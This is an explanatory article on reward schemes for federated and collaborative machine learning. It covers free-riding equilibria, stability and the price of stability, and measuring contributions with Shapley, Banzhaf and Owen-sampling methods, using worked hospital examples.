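# Paying contributors in collaborative machine learning: incentive schemes from game theory

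## How collaborative learning works and what a reward scheme has to do

In collaborative learning, several parties train one machine-learning model while each keeps its data to itself. The best-known form is federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for models that learn from data on people's phones. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have since tried the method. Taking part requires money and effort, but anyone who holds the finished model can copy it for free, so each party has a reason to leave the work to the others. A reward scheme is a published rule that sets what each party receives for its contribution. Researchers design these rules with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

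Three imaginary hospitals, A, B and C, want a shared model for spotting a disease in scans. A holds 6,000 labelled scans, B holds 3,000 and C holds 1,000. Privacy rules forbid them to pool the records. Many real hospitals are in the same position. Boutros notes in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (2026) that there may be many patients in total, but their records are held in many separate health systems.

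### One round of federated averaging

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's answers fit the examples. In federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, this happens in rounds. The server (whoever coordinates the training, say a university) begins a round by sending the current model to the hospitals, which are the participants. Each hospital trains its copy on its own scans, usually going through them several times in small batches, and sends back the changed parameters. This is its update. The server then averages the three results number by number, weighting each hospital by its share of the 10,000 scans:

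new model = 0.6 × A's model + 0.3 × B's model + 0.1 × C's model

The new model goes out to the hospitals and the next round begins.

Averaging separately trained models does not always work. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 examples. Averaging their parameters produced a network far worse than either one when the two had started from different random parameters, but better than both when they had started from the same ones. This is why the server sends everyone the same model at the start of each round.

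A real round looks much the same. Four American cancer centres run a shared platform called the Cancer AI Alliance. One of them, Fred Hutch (2026), describes a project on the platform to predict which patients need early radiation for cancer that has spread to their bones. Each centre trains the model on roughly 70% of its own patient records and returns the parameters, which a central component merges. The centres later test the merged model on the remaining 30%.

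The server receives only a few lists of numbers. The smaller of the two digit-reading networks that McMahan and colleagues used had 199,210 parameters, so a hospital training it would send back that many numbers each round, whether it had trained on 6,000 scans or six. The scans never leave the hospital, so the server cannot count them, and the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 depend on the counts the hospitals report. The server also cannot directly check whether the doctors labelled the scans correctly, or whether a hospital that promised five passes over its data stopped after one.

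An update still reveals some information about the data behind it. McMahan and colleagues note that for a simple model whose inputs are word counts, the non-zero entries of an update show exactly which words a user typed. Secure aggregation guards against this by using cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates, but it also hides the individual updates, which are the server's only evidence about any single hospital.

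### Phones, institutions and unlike data

Three hospitals form a cross-silo federation, a small group of organisations that each hold their own data. In a cross-device federation, the participants are phones or other gadgets. Both names come from the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019). According to *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022), cross-silo federations usually have fewer than a hundred participants, while cross-device federations can have millions. Phones typically join only while charging and on free wi-fi, so the server picks a random fraction of them for each round.

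The difference matters for rewards. With phones, one company runs the server and wants the model, so a reward scheme amounts to buying contributions from many strangers. The hospitals want the model for themselves, so they are both suppliers and customers. They also know one another and can sign a contract.

In both settings the data are usually heterogeneous, meaning that their distribution differs between participants. Many papers call this "non-IID", for "not independent and identically distributed". If all 10,000 scans were assigned to hospitals at random, the model's average error at any one hospital would match, in expectation, its error over the whole collection. Without random assignment, one hospital's error can be an arbitrarily bad guide to the overall error. If C is a children's hospital, its update will pull the model in a direction that the updates of A and B do not, and the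 server cannot easily tell from the update whether C's patients are different or its labels are wrong. A good reward scheme would pay C for data on different patients but not for wrong labels.

Practitioners often use "heterogeneity" to mean that participants have different amounts of data. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work with cross-silo federations. One of them, from oncology, described hospitals whose CT scans differ even in how long technicians wait between injections of contrast dye. About as many interviews as covered differences like these focused instead on data quantity, and on the complaint that participants with little data gain unfairly from those with a lot.

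### The costs and the prize

Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning*, attribute the reluctance to contribute to the computing power and bandwidth that training uses, and to the risk that updates may leak private information. These are reasonable concerns for phones, but institutions have others. Few of the people whom Kuo and colleagues interviewed worried about computing, because their datasets were small. They talked about the engineering work needed to build a common data format (one client's "address" is another's "location"), the need for approval from each legal department, and data that a company regards as its edge over competitors. Topaloglu, who leads the US National Cancer Institute's work on clinical research informatics, also mentions the cost of setting up on the page *Questions Answered*. Much of this is a fixed cost that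 a hospital bears before it has trained on a single scan, so a theory that includes only a cost per record will leave it out.

The jointly trained model is also an unusual reward because every participant can have a complete copy without making anyone else's worse. With a cash prize of €90,000, by contrast, every euro for hospital A would be a euro less for B or C. The easy arrangement is to give everyone the whole model, but this invites free-riding, which means enjoying the joint model while contributing little or nothing. To reward participants differently, a scheme must either move money between them or give some of them a deliberately weaker copy. Sharing the model also affects competition, since a drug company's advantage from having it shrinks when its rival has it too.

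### Four steps, two kinds of good behaviour

Every scheme follows the same four steps. The server publishes the reward rule, the participants choose how much to contribute and how honestly, somebody measures their contributions, and the participants receive their rewards.

Wang, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Incentivized Collaborative Learning*, give a version for clinics that are deciding whether to join a federation. The coordinator first announces a pricing plan, and each clinic commits to joining or stays out. The coordinator then picks some of the clinics that joined to do the training, and all that joined receive the model. The coordinator collects the money after that, at a price that depends on how much the model improved. A clinic whose price is negative gets paid. The order is important because each clinic has to decide before anyone knows how good the model will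 be.

Measuring each participant's contribution is the hard step. The simplest method, as Tu and colleagues describe it, is to rely on the dataset size that each participant reports. A more demanding method compares models trained with and without a given participant. The Shapley value refines this by averaging the difference over all the orders in which participants could have joined. These comparisons need a test set, which is held-out data the server can use to score a model. In a federation like the Cancer AI Alliance, the participants hold those records.

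A reward scheme has to get participants to contribute enough and to do so honestly. A rule that achieves one can easily undermine the other. If the server pays €5 for every scan a hospital reports, hospital B has a good reason to report 30,000 even if it has fewer. If the server pays a flat fee for joining, B has no reason to lie about its scans, but also no reason to train on more than a handful of them.

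### Four terms from game theory

Suppose the joint model is right in 91% of cases, each percentage point of accuracy is worth €10,000 to a hospital, and joining costs each hospital €40,000.

| Hospital | Accuracy alone | Value of the improvement | Net gain from joining | Net gain if C pays A €20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (6,000 scans) | 88% | €30,000 | −€10,000 | €10,000 |
| B (3,000 scans) | 85% | €60,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
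| C (1,000 scans) | 78% | €130,000 | €90,000 | €70,000 |

The hospital with the least data gains the most. Kuo and colleagues heard of the same pattern in real federations.

*Individual rationality* means that no participant does worse by joining than by working alone. The arrangement meets this condition only with the payment, because without it A, whose data matter most, loses €10,000. Wang and colleagues include this comparison in their definition of profit, which is the value of the joint model minus both the value of the model the participant could have trained alone and the price of taking part.

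A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing only its own choice. With the payment in place, it is an equilibrium for all three hospitals to join, since each would lose money by leaving. It is also an equilibrium for none of them to join, because if B and C stay out and A joins alone, A pays €40,000 and gets back the model it could have trained without joining. Tu and colleagues warn that a game may have several equilibria or none, and a scheme with a good equilibrium can still end up in a bad one.

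A scheme is *truthful* if honest reporting is each participant's best choice. A rule that tops up any hospital whose net gain falls below €10,000 is not truthful, because the server has to ask A how accurate A's own model is, and A can claim 89% instead of 88% and collect another €10,000. The framework of Wang and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the participants who do the training honestly disclose their individual gains. Under the stronger kind of truthfulness, honesty is A's best choice whatever B and C do, while under the weaker kind it only has to be A's best choice when B and C are honest too.

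*Budget balance* means that the payments sum to zero, so nobody outside the group has to put money in. In the table, C pays exactly what A receives. Tu and colleagues use the term more loosely, for total payments that stay within a given budget, which suits a federation with a sponsor.

### How real federations reward their members

Hardly any of these schemes are in use between institutions. Everyone Kuo and colleagues interviewed described federations based on legal contracts between organisations that already had a relationship. The members are typically similar in size, contribute roughly equally and all receive the final model. The interviewers found only one real case in which anyone estimated contributions, and it was done by a group of academics on a system separate from the federation's own.

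The AI Structural Biology Network, a group of nine drug companies, fits that description. In its first project, five of them (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) jointly trained OpenFold3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules bound to them, on more than 20,000 private structures. Apheris, the Berlin company that runs the platform, says on its web page *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* that the members that take part in a project receive the resulting model and own its weights. Apheris mentions no reward that grows with the number of structures a company supplies. The joint model outperformed every model trained on a single partner's data, and it led the strongest public model tested by about ten percentage points. This satisfies the accuracy part of individual rationality, but the companies' costs are private.

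When the members are hospitals, outside funders often cover the costs. The US National Cancer Institute pays for its own network and hopes the network will eventually earn enough to sustain itself. The institute's *Federated Learning* page lists four centres that it funds in 2026. The Cancer AI Alliance has $40 million in funding and the backing of seven technology companies. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center reports that each of the alliance's four members runs two of its eight pilot projects. This equal split is a kind of reward, but it doesn't depend on how much data each centre contributes.

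TuneLab comes closer to a published reward rule. The drug company Eli Lilly launched it in September 2025 to give small biotechnology firms the use of models trained on data that cost Lilly, by its own estimate, more than $1 billion. In return, the partners "contribute training data" through federated learning, according to Eli Lilly's *Lilly launches TuneLab platform* (2025). The software firm Revvity Signals offers the programme to its own customers, and its information sheet, *TuneLab-at-Revvity Federated Learning Program* (2026), sets the minimum contribution at 1,000 experimental data points a year, for example 200 molecules with five measurements each. Both old and new data count.

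The outside companies that combine the updates never see those measurements. Lilly instead relies on ordinary business safeguards. It approves each applicant, and the partner signs an agreement and hands over its experimental protocols. The rule has a single threshold, and the sheet lists no larger reward for a firm that supplies 50,000 points. Such a firm can expect the extra data to produce a model that better fits its own kind of molecules.

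## Why participants free-ride when everyone gets the same model

Ordinary federated averaging has no minimum contribution like TuneLab's, and it gives every participant the same model however much they contribute. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) proved in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* that if participants are self-interested, only one would collect any data under this rule, and it would collect the same amount as it would have on its own.

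### What a participant collects alone

Karimireddy and colleagues start with a single participant that pays a cost c for each data point. The cost can stand for a doctor's time spent labelling a scan, or for the risk of a privacy leak. In return the participant gets a model with accuracy a(m), which rises with the number of data points m, but by less and less. They assume that each extra bit of accuracy is worth the same to the participant, so accuracy and cost can share one unit:

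payoff = a(m) − c × m

Their worked example uses a formula simplified from standard results in learning theory. With a ceiling of 95% accuracy it reads:

a(m) = 0.95 − 2√(k/m)

Here k measures how hard the task is. Let k be 10 and c be 0.00001, so that 1,000 data points cost as much as one percentage point of accuracy is worth. The three hospitals valued a percentage point at €10,000, so each scan costs €10. Below about 45 scans, the formula gives a negative accuracy, which counts as zero.

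| Points collected | Accuracy | Cost, in percentage points | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75.0% | 1.0 | 74.0 |
| 2,000 | 80.9% | 2.0 | 78.9 |
| 4,642 | 85.7% | 4.6 | 81.1 |
| 10,000 | 88.7% | 10.0 | 78.7 |
| 20,000 | 90.5% | 20.0 | 70.5 |

The payoff peaks where the next data point adds exactly as much accuracy as it costs. A participant that already has m points gains about √k / m^1.5 from one more, which is the slope of a(m). Setting this equal to c and solving for m gives the best amount, m*:

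m* = k^(1/3) / c^(2/3) ≈ 4,642

A participant with lower costs collects more. At half the cost, m* is 7,368.

The payoff at m* is 0.95 − 3(kc)^(1/3). It turns negative once c exceeds 0.95³/27k, or about 0.0032, and from there on a participant working alone does best to collect nothing. (The paper prints this limit with 3k in place of 27k, which is a misprint, since its own payoff formula gives 27k.)

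### Why sharing the model adds no data

Now suppose that ten participants with different costs pool their data and all receive the resulting model. The proof takes four steps.

1. A data point that somebody else paid for improves the model as much as one's own. Each participant therefore has a target for the total, and the target is the m* it would collect alone. If the others supply less than that, it makes up the difference. If they supply more, it adds nothing.
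2. The cheapest participant has the highest target. In a Nash equilibrium the total cannot be lower than this, because the cheapest participant would gain by topping it up.
3. All the other participants have lower targets, so the total is already past the point where another data point would repay them. If one of them were contributing, it would gain by contributing less.
4. That leaves the cheapest participant as the only contributor, and it stops at its own m*.

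If the lowest cost per data point is 0.00001, the participant with that cost collects 4,642 points, and all ten participants get a model with 85.7% accuracy. Its payoff is 81.1, the same as if it had worked alone, while the other nine each get 85.7 because they collected no data.

More generous arrangements fail because each participant would gain by not collecting data. If all ten kept collecting 4,642 data points each, they would have 46,416 data points and a model with 92.1% accuracy. A participant that stopped would lower the accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points and save costs worth 4.6 percentage points.

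The table compares three arrangements, with costs so close to 0.00001 for everyone that the differences don't affect the figures.

| Arrangement for ten participants | Total points collected | Accuracy | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 46,416 | 85.7% | 81.1 |
| All get the full model, each acts selfishly | 4,642 | 85.7% | 85.3 |
| All agree on the total with the highest combined payoff | 21,544 | 90.7% | 88.5 |

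No participant is worse off than it would be alone, so the arrangement is individually rational. But collaborating has only saved costs and has not produced a better model. If the costs are exactly equal, the total is still 4,642, but the theory no longer determines who collects it. One participant might collect all of it, or each might collect 464.

Karimireddy and colleagues apply the result to a hypothetical law that makes developers of self-driving cars share their driving data. The firms would cut back on driving until each was training on roughly as much data as before the law, even though lawmakers had hoped to give each firm more.

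Participants also fail to solve problems that are too expensive for any one of them to solve alone. Suppose each data point costs about 0.005, which is above the 0.0032 limit. Ten participants could share the cost of collecting 342 data points and get a model with 61% accuracy. Each would bear a cost equal to 17 percentage points of accuracy and still be well ahead. But by the same argument as before, the participant with the lowest cost would have to collect all of the data itself, which isn't worth it, so nobody collects anything. Karimireddy and colleagues write that this "defeats one of the main motivations of federated learning".

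Their proof misses one exception. If all ten participants have the same cost of 0.005, there is a second equilibrium in which each collects about seven points and the model reaches 21% accuracy. Mathematically, any difference in cost, however small, eliminates this equilibrium. As a general remedy for free-riding, Karimireddy and colleagues propose giving a weaker model to participants that contribute less.

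### When it matters whose data they are

The proof assumes that every data point is equally useful to every participant. Karimireddy and colleagues call this a significant limitation, and Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, found that the assumption failed in an experiment. They used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters grouped by writer, and picked the two writers with the most samples, 1,047 between them. They trained a small image classifier on sets of 10 to 450 characters, varying the share from each writer, and repeated the process 100 times. At every size, the classifier's loss (a measure of its errors) on the first writer's characters fell steadily as that writer's share of the training set rose. Two writers are a small sample, but the result fits what researchers already knew about adapting models to individual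 users.

Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, build this into the theory by giving each participant's data a relevance weight for each of the others, where 1 means as useful as one's own data and 0 means useless. Suppose that in the running example the ten participants have equal costs and a point from anyone else counts for a tenth of one's own. Each participant still aims for the equivalent of 4,642 points, collecting 2,443 itself and receiving the equivalent of 2,199 from the other nine. The total rises to about 24,400, because participants can no longer fully replace their own data with other people's, but each one's accuracy is still only 85.7%.

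So differences in data can make free-riding milder, but they can also stop participants from settling on how much to contribute. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021), in *One for One, or All for All*, study participants that each want to reach a target accuracy with as little data as possible. They call an outcome stable if every participant reaches its target and none could still reach it after contributing less. A stable outcome exists if participants can adjust their contributions smoothly and their own data always help them by at least some minimum amount. Without those conditions, there may be none.

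Their counterexample has three participants, here hospitals A, B and C, that can each take one sample or none. A's sample answers A's and B's questions, B's answers B's and C's, and C's answers C's and A's. Answering all three questions takes two samples, but whichever two hospitals take them, one already gets its answer from the other, so it stops sampling. The third hospital then has no answer and takes a sample, which lets another hospital stop, and the cycle continues.

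Procaccia and colleagues found a similar circle of three under a more conventional accuracy guarantee. They also proved that in their setting an equilibrium always exists if participants may choose at random. Suppose an answer is worth 1 to a hospital and a sample costs 0.1. In equilibrium, each hospital takes a sample with probability 0.9 and has a 1% chance of ending up with no answer. Its average payoff is 0.9, the same as if it ignored the others and took its own sample.

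### What stable outcomes cost

Even when a stable outcome exists, it can be wasteful. Game theorists measure the waste with the *price of stability*, the total cost of the best equilibrium divided by the total cost under full cooperation. Blum and colleagues proved that it can be on the order of √n for n participants.

In one construction, a single participant has data that are useful to everybody. Suppose a general hospital and 100 specialist clinics each need one unit of useful data. A unit from the hospital is worth a tenth of a unit to each clinic, and a unit from a clinic is worth a tenth of a unit to the hospital. The clinics' data are useless to one another. If everyone cooperates, the hospital collects ten units, which is enough for all of them. But the hospital needs only one unit for itself, so it cuts back. The clinics then have to collect their own data, which help the hospital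 so much that it stops collecting. In the only stable outcome, each clinic collects one unit and the hospital collects none, so the group collects 100 units when ten would have been enough.

Blum and colleagues also show that this waste can sometimes be avoided. When benefits are mutual and add up in this simple way, and everyone has the same target, any best stable outcome uses as little data as full cooperation would, provided everybody contributes.

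Participants may also end up in a worse equilibrium than necessary. Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with Alice and Bob, who face two kinds of case. 98% of Alice's cases are of the first kind and 2% of the second, and Bob's proportions are reversed. Each wants to be 95% sure of a model that errs on at most 1% of their own cases, so each needs the training data to include both kinds. If each labels one of their own cases at random, there is a 96% chance that they have one of each kind. These two labels are enough, and neither person can stop without missing the target, so this is an equilibrium. In another equilibrium, Bob labels nothing and Alice labels 149 cases, the fewest that make her 95% sure of having seen her rare kind. Bob meets his target without labeling anything, and Alice would miss hers if she labeled fewer.

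Alice and Bob could avoid this by talking to each other, since the good outcome is stable once they reach it. Talking would not be enough in a second example, where Bob meets his target without any data and so contributes nothing in every equilibrium, although a few of his rare cases would save Alice a lot of labelling. Procaccia and colleagues, who constructed this example, prove that the price of stability in such cases grows without limit as the error ε that participants tolerate shrinks, but very slowly, in proportion to log(1/ε). If participants want 95% confidence and tolerate one error in a million, the best equilibrium in this example costs only about 1.8 times as much as cooperation. The gap that Blum and colleagues found is much more worrying for a large federation. Procaccia and colleagues propose a planner who assigns the contributions and reimburses their cost.

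### Whether participants behave this way

Blum and colleagues tested how little data a participant could contribute and still reach its accuracy target. They gave four simulated participants 1,600 training images each from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, and gave two of them harder images than the others. Each participant wanted 70% accuracy on its own held-out images, and training started from a network that already had 55%. When everyone used all their data, federated averaging satisfied all four by the tenth pass in all 100 runs. When one participant, chosen at random, used only a quarter of its data, it still had a 94% chance of reaching its target. None of them reached the target by training alone, even with half of their data. With an algorithm that reduces the load on participants that have already met their targets, the participant using a quarter of its data succeeded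 only 45% of the time. The experiment shows that there was an opportunity to free-ride, but the simulated participants made no choices of their own.

Whether a real organisation would free-ride depends first on what its data cost. The theorem is about collecting new data, but a hospital that has already labelled its scans for its own purposes pays very little to include another one. If the cost is €0.10 a scan rather than €10, the target total in the running example rises from 4,642 scans to 100,000. Hospitals A, B and C have only 10,000 between them, so all three would contribute all their scans. The theory fits best where each new data point is expensive, as in self-driving, or where a company sees its records as an edge over its rivals.

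The participants also have to know something about one another's costs, or at least how much data the others are collecting. Procaccia and colleagues assume that costs are known, arguing that a platform can post a price per label or meter the computing. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that how a firm collects its data may be a trade secret. If a firm wrongly expects another with lower costs to collect the data, the group may end up with even less data than the theorem predicts.

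The theorem also assumes that participants choose only once, but organisations often train together repeatedly. Zhang, Ma and Chen (2021), in *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, analyse a game that repeats forever, where participants punish those that stop cooperating. They found that some participants that would free-ride in a single round become at least partial contributors. In the running example, suppose ten participants with equal costs have agreed to collect 2,154 data points each, which is best for the group. One that collects nothing gains 1.9 percentage points of payoff in that project. If the others respond by returning to the selfish level of 464 data points each, it loses 3.3 percentage points in every later project. It therefore loses overall unless it cares much less about future projects than about this one. But the others can respond only if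 they notice the cheating, and the server cannot count the scans. A participant might even send a fake update to hide that it did no training.

According to *Federated Learning and Free-riding in a Competitive Market* (2024), earlier studies of free-riding largely left out competition. In the theorem, the participant with the lowest data-collection cost doesn't mind that nine others benefit from its data. But a drug company whose nine partners are also its competitors would have a reason to collect less data for the shared model than it would for itself, because its data would help them compete.

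There appears to be no documented case of an organisation deliberately free-riding in a working federation. The complaints that Kuo and colleagues heard were about participants that have little data, not ones that hold data back. The contracts in the federations they studied cover matters such as the training procedure, the data each member should provide and the penalties for breaking the agreement. A contract cannot prevent cheating, but it gives the other members a legal way to retaliate. Kuo and colleagues also list requiring members to train on similar quantities of data as one way to keep contributions fair. They conclude that real federations have a fundamentally different incentive structure from the ones academics study.

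Free-riding would be hard to spot even if it were common. The incentive problem may also harm projects earlier, since Kuo and colleagues found that projects most often fail while the organisations are still negotiating over infrastructure costs, privacy and incentives. One researcher blamed a project's collapse on the client company, which was less interested in a finished product than the researchers were.

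## Measuring contribution with the Shapley value

A federation that wants to give more to members that contribute more needs to measure each member's contribution. Dataset size is a poor measure even when members report it honestly, because 1,000 scans of unusual patients may improve a model more than another 3,000 scans of the usual ones. How much a member improves the joint model is a better measure, but it depends on who has already joined. A hospital would seem to contribute much more if it joined first than if it joined after a similar hospital. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution for joint ventures of any kind, which is to average each member's contribution over every order in which the members could have joined.

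### The utility of a coalition

A coalition is any subset of the participants, such as one hospital or the whole group. The utility of a coalition S, written v(S), is the worth of the model its members would train together. *Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets the utility of the empty coalition to zero and, where a test set is available, measures the utility of every other coalition by how well its model performs on that set.

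Suppose hospitals A, B and C begin a new project to train a model for a yes-or-no diagnosis that a coin toss would get right half the time. A coalition's utility is then how many percentage points its model's accuracy is above 50%.

| Coalition | Accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20 |
| B | 70% | 20 |
| C | 60% | 10 |
| A and B | 74% | 24 |
| A and C | 80% | 30 |
| B and C | 80% | 30 |
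| A, B and C | 84% | 34 |

A and B treat similar patients, so B's scans add 20 points on their own but only 4 when A's are already included. C treats different patients and adds 10 points to any coalition it joins.

Accuracy is often a poor choice of utility. If only one scan in a hundred shows the disease, a model that never finds it is 99% accurate. For such unbalanced data, Chen and colleagues prefer the macro F1 score, which counts the rare class as much as the common one. The test set also matters. If C is a children's hospital and all the test scans come from adults, C's data may seem to add nothing. Sometimes nobody can supply a suitable test set, and the server has to rely on indirect signs of quality.

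### The Shapley value of each hospital

The three hospitals could join in six different orders. In each order, a hospital's marginal contribution is the rise in utility when it arrives.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 20 | 10 |
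| **Average** | **12** | **12** | **10** |

The averages are the Shapley values. The general formula for participant i among n participants reaches the same result without listing the orders:

φ(i) = (1/n) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / binom(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i, and binom(n − 1, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size that the other participants can form. The formula averages i's marginal contribution over all coalitions of the same size, then averages the results over the sizes. Hospital A adds 20 to an empty coalition, an average of 12 to a coalition of one (4 to B and 20 to C), and 4 to a coalition of two. Its Shapley value is the average of 20, 12 and 4, which is 12.

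The *leave-one-out value*, a simpler measure, is the utility that the full group loses when one participant drops out. It needs only one extra model per participant. Without A the utility falls from 34 to 30, so A's value is 4. B's is also 4, and C's is 10. This badly underpays A and B, because the utility falls only slightly if one of them leaves and the other stays, but by 24 points if both leave. Valuing each hospital by what it achieves alone overpays them instead. The values are then 20, 20 and 10, a total of 50 points for a model worth 34, because this method counts what A and B have in common twice.

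### Four axioms

Pejo, Biczok and colleagues note in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2025) that the Shapley value is provably the only rule that satisfies four conditions at once. This uniqueness is the main reason researchers treat it as the standard.

*Efficiency* means that the values add up to the utility of the full group. The hospitals' values add up to 34, so a federation with €34,000 to share can pay them €12,000, €12,000 and €10,000 with nothing left over. The leave-one-out values add up to only 18.

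*Symmetry* means that two participants that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same value. A university hospital that contributes the same as a village clinic doesn't get a higher value because of its reputation or because it joined first.

The *null player* condition gives nothing to a participant that never improves any coalition's model, so free-riders should receive nothing. A participant whose data repeat someone else's can still receive credit. If B's scans were exact copies of A's, the two hospitals would share the credit equally, because B would add 20 points whenever it joined first.

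*Additivity* applies when the utility is the sum of two measures, such as scores on two separate diagnoses. A participant's value is then the sum of its values under each measure, so a federation can add a new measure without recalculating participants' values under the old ones.

None of the four ensures that a participant does better by joining. A's value is 12, but A alone could have trained a model worth 20. If the hospitals meant to sell one model and divide the proceeds, A might prefer to leave. Chen and colleagues also describe an alternative measure for this problem, the *least core*, which makes the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible. Here it again gives 12, 12 and 10, with a shortfall of 8 for A. No division could reduce the largest shortfall further, because A alone and B and C as a pair could produce 50 points in total, and there are only 34 to divide. The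 conflict is milder when every hospital also keeps a copy of the joint model, since the values then only determine how to divide an additional reward.

### The Banzhaf value and noisy scores

The Banzhaf value uses the same marginal contributions but gives every coalition equal weight. Hospital A adds 20 points alone, 4 when it joins B, 20 when it joins C and 4 when it joins both, so its Banzhaf value is the average, 12. The other two hospitals' Banzhaf values also equal their Shapley values, 12 and 10. The two measures differ when three participants overlap. Suppose three similar hospitals each reach 20 points alone, 24 in any pair and 25 all together. Each has a Shapley value of 8.33 and a Banzhaf value of 7.25. The Banzhaf values add up to 21.75, so the federation would have to rescale them before dividing a budget of 25.

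Some researchers accept this loss of efficiency because measured utilities are noisy. Training involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so the same coalition's accuracy varies slightly between runs. With ten participants, a tenth of a participant's Shapley value depends on a single comparison, between its own model and no model, and another tenth on what it adds to the other nine. The Banzhaf value weights 512 comparisons equally. If each utility has an independent random error of about one point, the typical error is about 0.2 points in a Shapley value and 0.06 in a Banzhaf value. Part of this advantage disappears when participants' data overlap, because Banzhaf values and the gaps between them are then usually smaller than for Shapley values.

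*Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (KhademSohi, Hemmati and colleagues, 2025) describes the Banzhaf value as a robust alternative in noisy settings. The paper's experiment used various contribution scores to choose which participants trained in each round and how much weight their updates got, but Banzhaf scores led to a more accurate final model than estimated Shapley scores in only 3 of 30 settings. The server was limited to four evaluations per participant in each round, so the result may not hold with more evaluations.

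### The cost of exact values

The exact Shapley value requires the utility of every coalition, and n participants can form 2^n coalitions, including the empty one. Each non-empty coalition needs its own model, so three hospitals need seven models and ten need 1,023. Twenty need more than a million, which would take about 120 years to train at one hour per model. The participants would also have to take part in the training, since nobody else has their data.

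#### Sampling orders of arrival

The oldest shortcut is to look at only some of the orders:

1. Draw a random order of the participants.
2. Train a model on the first participant's data, then on the first two participants' data, and so on, noting how much the utility rises each time.
3. Repeat with new orders and average the rises for each participant.

The error depends on luck. Hospital A adds 20 in half of the orders and 4 in the other half, so an estimate from one order is always 8 points off. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, to 2 points after 16 orders and 1 point after 64. (With three hospitals it would be silly to sample, but the same arithmetic applies to thirty.)

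Chen and colleagues explain how to use the orders better. Participants that come early tend to add more, so one that lands near the front too often by chance gets too high a score. *Structured sampling* avoids this by placing the participant being scored equally often in every position. *Guided sampling* balances only the first few positions, where the gains are large. The server can also stop partway through an order once the coalition is about as good as the full group, because the remaining participants can add almost nothing. According to *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026), methods of this general kind cut the number of model evaluations for n participants from 2^n to the order of n log² n, with a controllable error. For twenty participants, that is a few hundred evaluations instead of a million.

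#### Rebuilding models from stored updates

A few hundred training runs are still too many for most federations. The next shortcut reuses the updates that participants have already sent. To build a coalition's model, the server averages only the updates from its members. If A holds 6,000 scans and C holds 1,000, the model for the coalition of A and C is six sevenths of A's model plus one seventh of C's. The server scores this model on its test set, and no hospital has to retrain.

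In the round-by-round version of this method, the server rebuilds a model for every coalition in each round, scores them all and calculates the Shapley values for that round. At the end it adds up each participant's values over the rounds, which additivity allows because the total gain is the sum of the gains in each round. The federation trains once instead of 2^n times. It still has to score 2^n models in every round, but scoring takes much less computation than training.

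GTG-Shapley (Guided Truncation Gradient Shapley) also reduces the amount of scoring. According to Pejo and colleagues, it does this in three ways: it skips a round if the joint model barely improved, it uses only a sample of the orders while making sure that each participant comes early equally often, and it stops partway through an order when the next participant would add too little.

Rebuilding the models saves work, but it slightly changes what the server measures. In round ten, every coalition's model starts from a joint model that has already learned from everyone's data for nine rounds, so the server measures what C's latest update adds to a model that C has already helped to train. The exact Shapley value would instead measure what C adds to models trained without C.

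In *Ripple Shapley*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2026) object that scoring each round separately also misses how an early update changes the starting point for every later round. Their method gives each training record an immediate contribution and a "ripple" that follows its effect through later rounds, using an approximation of how the joint model responds to small changes. Over 100 rounds, training with this method took about twice as long as ordinary training, while three older Shapley methods took 9, 100 and 128 times as long. However, participants calculate the immediate contributions of their own records and report them to the server, so the payments depend on their honesty.

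#### Owen sampling

The game theorist Guillermo Owen found another way to write the Shapley value in 1972. Imagine that every other participant joins a coalition with probability q, and let e(q) be what hospital A adds to such a random coalition on average. A adds 20 if B is absent and 4 if B is present, so:

e(q) = 20 × (1 − q) + 4 × q = 20 − 16q

When q = 0, no other contributors are present, so e(q) is A's value alone, 20. When q = 1, all of them are present, so e(q) is A's leave-one-out value, 4. When q = 0.5, e(q) is A's Banzhaf value, 12. Owen proved that the Shapley value is the average of e(q) over all q from 0 to 1, which here is also 12.

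KhademSohi and colleagues built this into a method called FedOwen. The server picks a few evenly spaced values of q and draws random coalitions for each one. It adds each coalition's members one at a time in random order and averages the gains. When the remaining members could hardly improve the model further, it stops adding them and uses the saved evaluations for a new coalition.

The estimate approaches the exact value as the numbers of q values and coalitions grow, but it can be far off with few values of q. The main experiments used two. If these are 0.5 and 1, the formula gives hospital A a score of 8 instead of 12. Ten evenly spaced values from 0.1 to 1 would give 11.2.

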